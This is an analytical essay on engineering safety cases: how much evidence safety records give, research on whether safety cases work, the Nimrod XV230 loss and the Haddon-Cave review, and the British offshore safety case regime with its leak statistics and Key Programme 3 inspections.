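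The record of the whole industry is more informative. Ten years without a catastrophe at any of 200 installations would raise the same reviewer's confidence in the claim from 50 to about 86 per cent. Two or more catastrophes would be strong evidence against the claim, but a single catastrophe is less than twice as likely under the higher rate as under the claimed rate, so operators could plausibly call it bad luck.

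These figures assume that the installations are independent, meaning that a catastrophe at one doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe at another. Real platforms often share valve designs, contractors and weather. When one cause can affect many platforms at once, accidents come in clusters with longer gaps between them. In the extreme case where all 200 platforms would fail together or not at all, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe under the true rate would return to 99 per cent, and the industry's record would be no more useful than one platform's.

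The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same for every platform in every year. Corrosion makes old platforms more dangerous, so a good record from their early years may understate their later risk. And an industry's record can only be used to check the average rate. If 180 platforms met the claim of one catastrophe in 10,000 years and 20 had a rate of about one in 110, the average would still be one in 1,000, and the number of catastrophes would not show which 20 platforms had bad safety cases. This is a numerical example of the opacity that Wijen described in general terms.

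Regulators can test parts of a safety case much sooner by counting smaller events. Suppose the operator calculated a risk of one catastrophe in 10,000 years by multiplying three estimates: a serious gas leak every 10 years, a 1 in 10 chance that the gas ignites, and a 1 in 100 chance that the fire-water system then fails. Across 200 installations, the first estimate implies about 20 leaks a year. If operators report 60, leaks are about three times as frequent as estimated, and the regulator can know this within a year.

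But leak records can't be used to check the other two estimates. If blocked nozzles have raised the chance of fire-water failure to 1 in 10, the risk is ten times what the safety case claims, even if gas leaks as often as predicted. Operators would have to measure the water flow to find this error, because starting the pumps would not reveal the blocked nozzles. In 50 flow tests spread across the installations, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 99.5 per cent if the failure rate were 1 in 10, and about 40 per cent if it were the claimed 1 in 100.

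Records of leaks, failed tests and near misses, which engineers call precursor data, therefore help only with hazards that somebody has identified and measured in the right place. They also depend on honest reporting. Kell argues that if a company rewards a project for having no lost-time injuries, the project will report none, perhaps after a three-hour meeting about whether a cut finger counts. Dekker (2025) likewise warns in *Now playing* that overconfidence in incident-free records encourages people to keep quiet about risk.

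### Do safety cases work?

Researchers have put far more effort into improving safety cases than into finding out whether they make systems safer. Rae and colleagues trace the first mention of safety cases in the journal *Safety Science* to 1996, when industry was already using them widely. Over the next twenty years, researchers borrowed a model of argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, turned it into a simplified notation and wrote rules for applying it. Rae and colleagues call the result "a wealth of elaboration, and a near-total absence of evaluation", and they make the same complaint about most other methods in safety management.

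The main attempt to assess the evidence is a review for the American space agency NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). An assurance case applies the method of the safety case to other properties as well, such as security. As Habli and colleagues describe the review, it drew on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and extracted seven claims about what assurance cases do:

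- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better.
- They organise information better.
- They meet the demands of modern certification.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They provide a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

The first claim is nearly circular unless somebody can define "suitable" in advance. The last three could be true of a safety case that left the risk unchanged, since an operator can get its certificate quickly and defend itself well in court while the nozzles stay blocked. Only the middle three describe ways a case might help engineers control a hazard, and even these don't amount to a claim that it does. The evidence for all seven is thin, because practitioners were reporting on their own work and the literature contained very little systematic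 empirical research.

In *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases* (2020), Graydon tried to make such claims testable. He proposed a template for hypotheses that one form of argument gives a particular person more of a particular kind of value than an alternative would. For example, an experiment could test whether a diagram of the argument helps an assessor find more errors than the same argument in prose. Habli and colleagues find the hypotheses interesting but object that they are numerous, small and hard to fit together. The template also leaves out the type of system and the setting, which may matter more than the form of the argument.

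Habli and colleagues propose asking whether a safety case regime does better than the alternatives, such as detailed standards written for one industry, and under what conditions. They set aside the question of whether safety cases have any effect. Safety cases almost certainly do, if only because they cost money that could have paid for other safety activities. Habli and colleagues want researchers to set out rival accounts of how a safety case changes what people do, including some unfavourable ones, and to look for observations that fit one account better than another.

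One account, for example, might be that writing a safety case improves engineers' understanding of their system. If so, some design changes should start with a question that came up during the writing, and software that generates the argument automatically might remove the benefit. If the case is instead an enabling device, as the rival account holds, effort should peak just before approval and the design should stay the same. Habli and colleagues suggest that a study might also find that an account holds only under certain conditions, such as when engineers expect the regulator to review their case rigorously. That would link the quality of a safety case directly to the scrutiny it receives.

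Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the records that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood and controlled software failures better, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make very little difference to the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, which engineers know well, but might reduce safety events in a pilotless aircraft that steers itself along the taxiway. Even there, too much rigour could be harmful if mathematical notation stopped the people involved from understanding one another.

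The study would be expensive, and few companies would pay to do the same safety work in several ways. Habli and colleagues would prefer experiments but consider case studies, in which researchers observe one approach in its normal industrial setting, more practical. They expect substantial advances to come from a programme that builds on many studies, because each one tends to be small and open to error. Even a case study requires access to confidential safety cases, which companies rarely publish.

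More recent research still concentrates on other questions. Gohar and colleagues' 2026 paper is about how to document challenges to an argument, and Lim and colleagues' is about what people in construction consider clutter. Neither measures whether a safety case made anything safer. The critical literature also comes from a small circle of researchers. Rae co-wrote the manifesto and the papers on enabling devices and audits, and Rob Alexander co-wrote the manifesto and the paper with Habli. Their agreement that the evidence is poor therefore counts for less than agreement among independent researchers would.

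Habli and colleagues stress that poor evidence that safety cases work does not show that they fail, and there are good reasons to think that making engineers explain why a system is safe could help. Practitioners' approval adds little to those reasons because, as Habli and colleagues also point out, even in the worst case, producing a safety case would still give engineers the impression that it was valuable.

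## What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case, and what changed afterwards?

Most safety cases stay confidential, but a crash led to a detailed public account of the one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he set out his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

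### The fire

A duct carrying air at about 400 degrees ran through a bay in the lower fuselage, close to the fuel system. The danger had built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original cross-feed duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a supplementary air-conditioning system that drew on the same hot air, and in about 1989 it added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment.

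Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct started the fire, but he was less sure where the fuel came from. According to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he thought a tank had most probably overflowed during refuelling, and that the next most likely source was a leaking coupling between fuel pipes.

If the tank overflowed, the fire may have started without anything on the aircraft having broken. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that the overflow valve and the duct would both have been working as designed. Perfect maintenance might therefore not have prevented the fire, but someone who studied how the aircraft's parts were arranged could have foreseen it.

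Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, so that engineers would find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before an accident. The Nimrod had entered service in 1969, so its engineers had to write a case for a design that was already more than thirty years old.

### Three organisations and one hazard

Work on the case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said the ministry had "entirely outsourced" the case to the manufacturer. His earlier summary is more exact, and the difference matters because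 the ministry's team made the final judgement on the fatal hazard.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning it had not settled how to deal with them, and 30 per cent "unclassified", without a risk category. The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, the company's reports only vaguely recommended further work.

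At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, failed to read the reports carefully and also signed off the work. The team then worked through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

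Meyer and Rowan's "logic of confidence and good faith" describes QinetiQ and the ministry's team well, because each relied on work it had not checked. It does not describe BAE Systems if the company's managers knew how much was missing.

All three organisations also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. As the earlier calculation showed, a clean record is weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. The Nimrod's record was even weaker evidence because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about half as old as the aircraft, and the air force had begun to fly the fleet much harder in the late 1990s. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

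The finished case contained false statements about the part of the aircraft where the fire began, and the Military Aviation Authority lists several of them:

| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only when the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply the extra air conditioning |
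| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

If the estimate in the last row was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would imply 30 million flying hours, which would take about 3,400 Nimrods flying nonstop all year. If it was for each coupling, the error would be smaller, because an aircraft has many couplings, but according to the manual the estimate was still far too optimistic.

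A crew member could have corrected the second statement in a minute. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

### How the organisations responded

BAE Systems said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would try to learn from it. Haddon-Cave had already described BAE Systems as "a company in denial" throughout his review (quoted in News Sniffer, *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*).

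The company was right that the physical evidence was limited. Enemy forces had cut short the investigation at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But the uncertainty was mainly about where the fuel came from. Fuel from either of the two most likely sources would have needed the hot duct to ignite it, so proper treatment of H73 could have helped in either case. The findings about open hazards and unread reports do not depend on the wreckage.

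The Ministry of Defence apologised for its mistakes. The leader of its project team had told the inquest that somebody made a mistake in the hazard assessment, and that with hindsight the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly. A BBC report of his evidence is available in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

### Was the analysis never done, or was it the wrong analysis?

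Most of the failures were gaps between policy and practice:

| Failure | Gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems left hazards open and unclassified | Policy-practice | The purpose of the exercise was to assess the hazards |
| The case misdescribed the duct and the fire protection | Policy-practice | A competent check of the aircraft would have corrected it |
| QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read | Policy-practice | This broke the regulations and standards for its role |
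| The ministry's team did not follow its own safety management plan or properly appoint an independent safety adviser | Policy-practice | The procedures existed and the team did not carry them out |
| The ministry's team rated H73 as tolerable | Policy-practice | It made the required judgement, but on a plainly inadequate basis |
| Audits of military safety cases looked at process and neglected substance | Means-ends | An auditor could do the whole job and miss a false claim |
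| Staff could open the full Nimrod case on only one terminal, at a BAE Systems site | Means-ends | Even an accurate case would have told crews very little |

Haddon-Cave thought that proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk and saved XV230. By the test used earlier, the main gap was therefore between policy and practice.

Unlike an analyst in 2004, he knew which of the many hazards had killed people. His conclusion is still plausible, because the analysts had already given the hazard a number, and the facts they needed were in the fleet's leak records or known to its crews. Effective precautions were also available. After the crash, the ministry stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air and inspected their systems more closely, and neither measure required a new aircraft.

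The ministry's cuts help explain why the work was so poor. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the chapter of the Review on the ministry's finances and organisation, describes how a 1998 defence review set off years of savings. The logistics organisation that oversaw the project team had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years. In the same period the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the air force and let full airworthiness audits lapse. It also removed a tier of senior supervision above the project team's leader, who said he felt "abandoned".

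In 1998, a review team warned that resources for the Nimrod were shrinking as demands on it grew, but officials dismissed some of the team's concerns as "crew-room level, emotive comment". Bromley and colleagues trace gaps between policy and practice to a lack of will or capacity, and the ministry seems to have lacked some of both. This does not excuse BAE Systems for concealing unfinished work, or QinetiQ for signing reports it had not read.

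The argument for means-ends decoupling starts with the task itself, because the ministry's definition of a safety case invites the confirmation bias that Leveson described. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, quotes the Review's finding that the rules gave limited practical guidance on how to build a case. *DesCert* adds that the Nimrod case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition should never meet outside the engine's combustion chamber. A case that covered every possible failure in full detail would not have solved this, because no evaluator would have had the resources to find its flaws.

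The age of the aircraft made things worse. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old aircraft were often "archaeological exercises" in decades-old design documents. An engineer could search those documents conscientiously and never learn that the insulation had worn away. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had advised him that it was counterproductive to try to reconstruct the case somebody should have written during development. They thought anyone writing a safety case that late should look for hazards and decide where controls were inadequate.

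The third phase is the closest thing in the record to a test of this reading. BAE Systems had left hazards open, the ministry's team dealt with them, and the aircraft kept flying with the same duct and no fire protection in the bay. If the policy was only to have a completed safety case, the ministry carried it out and gained nothing, which is means-ends decoupling. But the team failed to do the analysis that would have given the case its value, so the third phase is not evidence that a good analysis would have been useless.

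The policy-practice reading therefore fits the loss of XV230 better, because the most damaging failures were breaches of existing requirements. The means-ends reading fits Haddon-Cave's criticism of military safety cases in general. He listed a dozen common faults, including excessive length, obscure language, equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and documents that sat unused on shelves. He described these as tendencies and did not count how many cases had each fault, so his list is weaker evidence than the record of the Nimrod case.

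### What Haddon-Cave proposed

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, which he still called "invaluable" in 2017. His recommendations for changing them, which Haddon-Cave repeated in that lecture, were:

- Rename them "Risk Cases", to make clear that they are about managing risk and do not assume safety.
- Have the regulator and the armed services write them, and stop outsourcing them to industry.
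- Give front-line maintainers and operators a major role.
- Keep one concise case for each type of aircraft throughout its life, backed by a single risk register.
- Make each case succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.
- Replace the official definition with "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

Several of these proposals address means-ends decoupling. A reviewer is more likely to notice a gap in a shorter case, and a mechanic who helps to write it can object that couplings leak every fortnight. But QinetiQ missed the open hazards because it did not read the reports at all, not because they were too long. Haddon-Cave proposed an independent authority for military airworthiness to address that problem.

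In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs how the government would carry out the recommendations. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) covers a new military aviation authority, the management of airworthiness, and the ministry's relationship with industry.

### The new regulator and its rules

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate and audit military flying. It is independent of the teams that buy and support aircraft, but it is still part of the defence organisation and gets its powers from the Defence Secretary.

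Under the ministry's rules, a named person must answer for each serious risk to life and keep it both tolerable and ALARP. In military aviation this is an aviation duty holder or, in some organisations, an accountable manager. The Nimrod project team's leader had complained of a lack of supervision, and the new arrangement makes it harder for a contractor, an adviser and a busy team to share the work without anyone taking responsibility for the risk. Naming someone doesn't guarantee that they will pay attention, though, since named people also signed the Nimrod safety case.

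The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205 Issue 8* requires a safety case for every aircraft on the military register or destined for it. The case must show that the aircraft is "safe to operate and operated safely". The "operated safely" requirement directly addresses a fault in the Nimrod case, whose writers did not know how crews used the duct.

The Military Aviation Authority also addressed safety cases that were written too late. *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) describes the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers make the best argument they can from whatever evidence exists after the design is final. The revised rule therefore sets four stages. The buyer writes a strategy before the project's first approval and a fuller basis for the case before the main approval. A live case follows for test flights, and another for service. In 2022 the authority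 made duty holders and accountable managers responsible for annual assurance of the live case.

Other guidance deals with the fault that Nimrod's analysts missed. A zonal hazard analysis looks at the parts that share a space in an aircraft, whatever systems they belong to, so it can reveal that fuel from one system may reach a hot pipe from another. AAPWG regulatory guidance on ageing aircraft warns that complying with a common industry standard may not be enough here, which is a form of the means-ends problem. An aircraft that has been in service for some time, or has changed its use, will probably need an analysis of the whole airframe.

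The ministry did not adopt every recommendation. The rules still use the name "safety case", and the ministry's 2023 standard still contains the definition that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace. He also proposed that the regulator own the cases, but the ministry did not adopt this either. During procurement, the official in charge of the programme is responsible for developing the case, and the people responsible for flying use it to manage risk in service. Not giving the regulator ownership was probably sensible, because it would then be checking its own work.

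### Did practice change?

The Military Aviation Authority's own audits found that the organisations it regulated had a poor understanding of how to develop and use safety cases, especially when buying new aircraft, because the rules did not define safety cases well. The authority also recognised that safety cases were "all too often" stores of evidence with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim. Some years after the Review, contractors and project teams were therefore still collecting documents without explaining how the documents showed that an aircraft was safe. As a result, the armed services often had to restrict how they used new aircraft in service.

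These findings look more like means-ends decoupling than the Nimrod failures did. The authority described well-intentioned people producing evidence that did little to support the argument. It did not accuse anyone of leaving hazards unassessed or signing reports they had not read. But auditors might not have detected cruder failures, and the authority gave no figures for how many safety cases had the problem.

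The restrictions on flying suggest that the early work had failed to influence the design. They also suggest that somebody had taken the remaining risk seriously enough to limit what an aircraft could do, which nobody did for the Nimrod before 2006.

The audit findings are also old. The Military Aviation Authority commissioned research in response to them, and the researchers reported in October 2016. It issued the revised rule and the first edition of its manual in 2019. Later editions repeat the findings to explain why the rule changed, so the findings are evidence about the first years of reform but provide little evidence about safety cases written since. They do show one real change in practice, because full airworthiness audits had lapsed before the crash, whereas the new authority audited safety cases, published an unwelcome result and rewrote its own rules.

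The authority has kept rewriting its rules. In November 2025 it issued new versions of those on auditing ageing aircraft and on managing their structural and mechanical integrity. By the end of May 2026, its regulations included another version of the integrity rule, the eleventh (Military Aviation Authority, 2026). These revisions could be the perpetual reform that Bromley and Powell predicted, or they could be the usual updates that regulators make to sound rules when equipment or organisations change. We can't tell which from the number of versions.

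Research on software gives a reason to doubt that rewriting rules is enough. In *Understanding safety engineering practice*, Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) use military software as their example and compare the practice that would produce a safe system, the practice that standards and procedures require, and the practice that engineers carry out. A difference between the second and third is a policy-practice gap. A difference between the first and second is the kind of design fault that leads to means-ends decoupling. They argue that reformers often choose a remedy before finding out which difference they face. For example, a checklist helps engineers follow a procedure but doesn't help if the procedure is wrong.

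British defence standards ask contractors to meet general objectives as well as individual clauses, which should discourage box-ticking. But an auditor can check a clause much more easily than an intention. Osborne and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a design is safe because of the standard or because its engineers cared enough to make it safe. In *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, Osborne (2024) judges that past attempts to improve software safety seem to have been largely ineffective, but he acknowledges that some of the evidence is anecdotal. His work offers a method for locating gaps but does not estimate how common each one is in British defence.

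Defence Equipment & Support, the part of the ministry that buys and maintains equipment, takes a more favourable view of the ministry's reforms. It credits the Review with "far-reaching improvements" and a stronger safety culture. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it offers no measurements of risk. Accident figures for such small fleets would be too sparse to show quickly whether the reforms had improved safety.

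An assessor could check a current safety case more directly by taking it to the hangar, choosing twenty of its statements about the aircraft, and asking a mechanic and a pilot whether they are true. Doing this for XV230 would have exposed false statements by revealing the missing fire protection and the duct that stayed hot in flight. The assessor would still need the zonal analysis to find hazards that nobody had written down.

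## What has the British offshore safety case regime produced since 1992?

British oil and gas operators have had to write safety cases since 1992, ten years longer than the teams that manage military aircraft. Their regulator doesn't own the platforms, and between 2004 and 2007 its inspectors went offshore and tested whether protective equipment worked as operators had assumed in their accepted cases. Leak counts also go back to the 1990s, so there is much more evidence about this regime than about military safety cases.

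### What Lord Cullen asked for

On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. According to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), the first was that operators should be required by law to submit a safety case for each installation. The case had to show, among other things, that the operator had identified the major hazards and the risks to people on board, and had appropriate controls in place.

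Cullen did not expect the safety case to be enough on its own. He wanted operators to audit regularly whether staff were following the safety management system. The regulator would review a selection of these audits and do more of its own as it saw fit. It would also inspect regularly to verify that the system's output was satisfactory. The operators' audits are adherence reviews, whereas inspecting the output can also reveal a fire-water system that doesn't spray.

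The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and the first safety case regulations followed in 1992. *Major Hazard (Asset Integrity) Key Performance Indicators* (Lauder, 2012), a paper by a policy manager at the industry's trade body, describes the regime. Operators must assess their major hazards and document how they will manage them. Design and construction rules made in 1996 added safety-critical elements, which are parts of an installation whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. Examples include gas detectors, emergency shutdown valves, fire-water systems and the temporary refuge, where the crew shelters from fire and smoke. Operators set performance standards for these elements, such as the longest time a valve may take to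 close, and appoint an independent competent person to monitor whether the equipment meets them.

The 2005 regulations required operators to review the whole safety case every five years. Holmes, Connolly and colleagues explain in *Managing Fire and Explosion Hazards on Offshore Ageing Installations* (2009) that the operator must confirm the case is still adequate, compare it with current standards, make any reasonably practicable improvements and send HSE a summary.

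The 2015 regulations implemented a European directive adopted after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico. They added major environmental damage to what a safety case must cover, required each company to have a corporate policy on preventing major accidents, and made HSE and the government's energy department joint regulators.

### Did operators change what they did?

People who worked under the regime say it changed practice. Lauder writes that the 1992 regulations "undoubtedly transformed" the industry's approach to hazards and greatly increased the effort put into preventing major accidents. Hopkins quotes Wilkinson, a former British safety case regulator, who said in 2002 that nearly all managers and most workers at hazardous installations thought safety cases had been very successful. In Wilkinson's own experience, they improved people's understanding of hazards and the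 controls needed to manage them. But Lauder spoke for the industry and Wilkinson had been a regulator, and Habli and colleagues warned that writing a safety case would feel valuable to engineers even if it achieved little.

A difference in equipment would be better evidence. Hopkins reports that rigs in British waters have higher standards of fire protection than rigs in the Gulf of Mexico. He attributes this to the ALARP duty, which lets the British regulator reject a weaker standard. His source is a paper by a former Shell auditor, not a survey of rigs. If Hopkins is right about the cause, the higher standards are due more to the legal duty than to the safety case.

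### The leak record

Operators must report leaks of oil, gas and other hydrocarbons, and each leak is classed as minor, significant or major. The figures below come from Lauder for the years up to 2009 and from HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) for 2012 and 2021. The 2025 figures are unvalidated HSE data from OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026). OEUK is the current name of Lauder's trade body.

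| Year | All reported releases | Significant and major releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 226 | 148 |
| 2000 | 270 | 125 |
| 2004 | 265 | 83 |
| 2009 | 187 | 85 |
| 2012 | 105 | 47 |
| 2021 | 91 | 16 |
| 2025 | 67 | 19 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. Lauder uses reporting years, so 2009 means 2009/10. The 2021 figure in the last column excludes spills of fuels such as diesel, which the 2025 figure includes. Even so, the fall is large, at 70 per cent for all releases and 87 per cent for the more serious ones.

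Serious releases fell by 44 per cent between 1996 and 2004, but total releases rose, so minor releases must have more than doubled, from 78 to 182. Crews probably began to report small leaks they would once have ignored, though they could instead have become better at preventing large leaks and worse at preventing small ones.

The recent figures are less steady than they look in the table. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites an industry count of 77 releases in 2022. The total rose to 85 in 2023, according to OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025), and to 92 in 2024, then fell to 67.

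Operators reported 17 hydrocarbon releases in the first three months of 2026, two fewer than a year earlier, according to OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026*. One was classed as major, the first since at least the start of 2023. It happened on 22 February, when 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. A leak of 1,050 kilograms of hydraulic oil on another installation two weeks earlier was classed as minor, so the classification depends on more than quantity.

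### Why the trend does not isolate the effect of safety cases

Every British installation came under the regulations, so there is no group of similar platforms without safety cases to compare them with. The data also don't show what happened before the regime, because Lauder's figures start in 1996 and HSE's detailed data start in 1992, the year of the first regulations.

Along with the safety case, the industry got a new regulator and, within four years, new rules on fire and explosion, management, and the design of wells and installations. Any of these changes might have reduced leaks without a safety case.

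Later campaigns targeted leaks directly. HSE's *KP3 Review* describes how HSE investigated every reported offshore release in 2000 and 2001 and shared what it learned about the causes. Serious releases fell from 125 in 2000 to 86 in 2002. They were down to 61 in 2008 but rose to 85 in 2009, although the safety case regulations had not changed. The industry responded by setting a target of halving all releases in three years, and two years later the total had fallen by a third. The number of leaks seems to depend on how much attention companies give them, and a safety case may or may not increase that attention.

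Falling production also makes the number of releases harder to interpret, because a field that produces less has less to leak. HSE publishes a rate that adjusts for production, which was 67 releases per million barrels of oil equivalent produced per day in both 2012 and 2021.

That is probably too pessimistic. In 2012 all the releases met the criteria of Britain's accident-reporting law, but the 2021 count included 28 that operators reported only because of the European directive. HSE appears to have divided all 91 releases by production. Counting only the other 63 would have given a rate of about 46, a fall of nearly a third. Even this comparison is approximate, because the reporting law changed in 2013.

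The trend is what one would expect if operators had begun to follow their safety cases. The regime probably contributed to it, but the figures can't show how much. Britain has had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but such accidents are so rare that a long gap is weak evidence of safety.

### Key Programme 3

By the early 2000s, HSE suspected that offshore plant was deteriorating. Low oil prices in the 1990s had led companies to cut their offshore workforces and then their maintenance, and in 2002 equipment in poor condition directly caused two deaths. The inspection programme that followed, Key Programme 3, ran from 2004 to 2007. Powell (2008), who was head of HSE's offshore division, describes it in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*.

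Inspectors visited nearly 100 installations (about 40 per cent of the total), run by 33 companies. The sample included fixed platforms, floating production vessels and ten mobile drilling rigs. HSE targeted its inspections, so the results do not necessarily represent the installations it did not inspect.

Three inspectors, usually two specialists from different fields and one regulatory inspector, rated each topic by colour. According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, they based the ratings on the company's answers to standard questions and on their own comments. The colours had these meanings:

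| Rating | Finding | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Major failing or breach of the rules | HSE considered enforcement |
| Amber | Isolated failure or incomplete system | HSE wrote to the company |
| Green | In order | None |
| White | Not tested, or no evidence | None |

The inspectors tested equipment as well as reading records. Holmes and colleagues list tests of fire pumps, fire and gas detectors, deluge systems (which drench an area with water), ventilation dampers in the temporary refuge, pressure safety valves, shutdown valves on the pipes that bring oil and gas aboard, and electrical equipment for explosive atmospheres. A safety case's claim that the crew would survive a leak depends on these systems.

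The inspectors judged the general state of the plant to be poor on more than half of the installations. Conditions varied widely, even within one company. Powell reports that structures and the main pipes and vessels were reasonably well controlled, but smaller parts such as valves were still in decline. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reports that the inspectors found a backlog of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance.

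Serious leaks were at about half their 1996 level while the inspectors were finding all this. Both results can be true because leak counts don't measure whether the deluge system would work once gas had ignited. A regulator who relied on those counts would have concluded that the industry was getting safer and missed the deterioration in its last defences.

The mobile rigs were in better overall condition than the production platforms, and Powell suggests commercial reasons. Owners can resell a rig, customers inspect it before and during hire, and it earns nothing while it is broken. But the rigs' safety-critical equipment was no better maintained. Deluge systems and the doors and ventilation of the temporary refuge caused particular concern, and Powell notes that all had been key issues after Piper Alpha. A customer can see whether the drill works, but the owner loses no money from a failed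 deluge system until there is a fire.

### Which gap did the inspectors find?

The programme mainly exposed a gap between policy and practice. The accepted cases assumed that operators would keep safety-critical equipment up to its performance standards, but many did not. By the test used earlier, this was a failure of implementation, because conscientious maintenance would have made the platforms safer.

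Some claims in the safety cases had little support. Many companies stated that continuous improvement had made their safety management better than average, though most of an industry is unlikely to be much better than its own average. Powell also found that few of these companies had any formal structure for achieving continuous improvement.

Part of the problem was means-ends decoupling, as in the pump test on the imaginary platform. Some performance standards were so general that nobody could measure whether the equipment met them. A company might use the same standard on all its installations even though their systems differed. Work orders often had weak links to the standards and no pass mark, so a technician could complete the job on a valve without finding out whether it closed in time. Companies also did too little end-to-end testing of their systems. Onshore managers therefore could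 not tell whether their equipment met its standards, even when the crew had finished every task.

Powell also saw evidence that offshore workers did not understand how the safety case led to the equipment they maintained. That may explain why none of them corrected such tests. A technician who knows that a valve must close within a certain time to keep gas out of the living quarters has a reason to object to a work order that doesn't require timing the closure.

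The results look worse for the regime at the level of the safety case document. These companies had written safety cases, and the regulator had accepted them, yet much of the plant was in a poor state. Lauder calls the inspection programme a "wake-up call" for the industry and the regulator, because the shortcomings had gone undetected "despite the robust major hazard regulation in place". But the inspections can't show what the platforms would have been like without safety cases. Companies under the same financial pressure might have cut maintenance even further.

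### After 2007

The results reached Parliament in a debate on 2 July 2008 marking twenty years since Piper Alpha, where the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions asked HSE to review the industry's progress. The review appeared in July 2009. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, reported good progress on the condition of plant but said more work was needed to sustain it. HR Exchange Network's *Developments in UK Asset Integrity Management* (2009) quotes HSE's finding of "considerably raised awareness" alongside its call for further progress. The industry said it had spent more than £3 billion on maintenance in three years.

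In 2009 companies also began pooling data on problems that Key Programme 3 had shown they were missing: leaks, faults found by the independent competent persons, and overdue maintenance on safety-critical equipment. By 2012 the voluntary scheme covered more than 80 per cent of British installations. Moderately serious faults fell from 10 or 11 per installation per quarter in 2009 to 8 or 9 in 2010. Some of these faults were administrative, so the decline is only rough evidence that equipment improved.

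This is recoupling of policy and practice, and it followed a sequence like the one at the toy factories. Inspectors checked practice directly, published an embarrassing result and returned to see what had changed. The accepted safety case alone had not produced recoupling.

Poor practice persisted despite the improvement. In 2021 HSE gave 332 scores for individual inspection topics, and 26 per cent were poor or worse. *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025) reports that this rose to 30 per cent of 477 scores in 2024. Maintenance was the most common fault in both years. HSE inspects weaker companies and more hazardous installations more often, so these percentages probably overstate how common poor practice is, but they show that inspectors still find it easily. The industry's own figures are more encouraging. OEUK's *Health & Safety* page reports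 that the maintenance backlog continued to fall in 2024.

HSE has run further programmes since, including one on ageing installations. In 2018 it warned the industry that safety standards were stagnating, as HSE Review recounts. Between 2022 and 2024 it inspected how 13 production companies were applying a set of principles for leaders. HSE (2025) credits that programme with major safety improvements, though it was assessing its own work.

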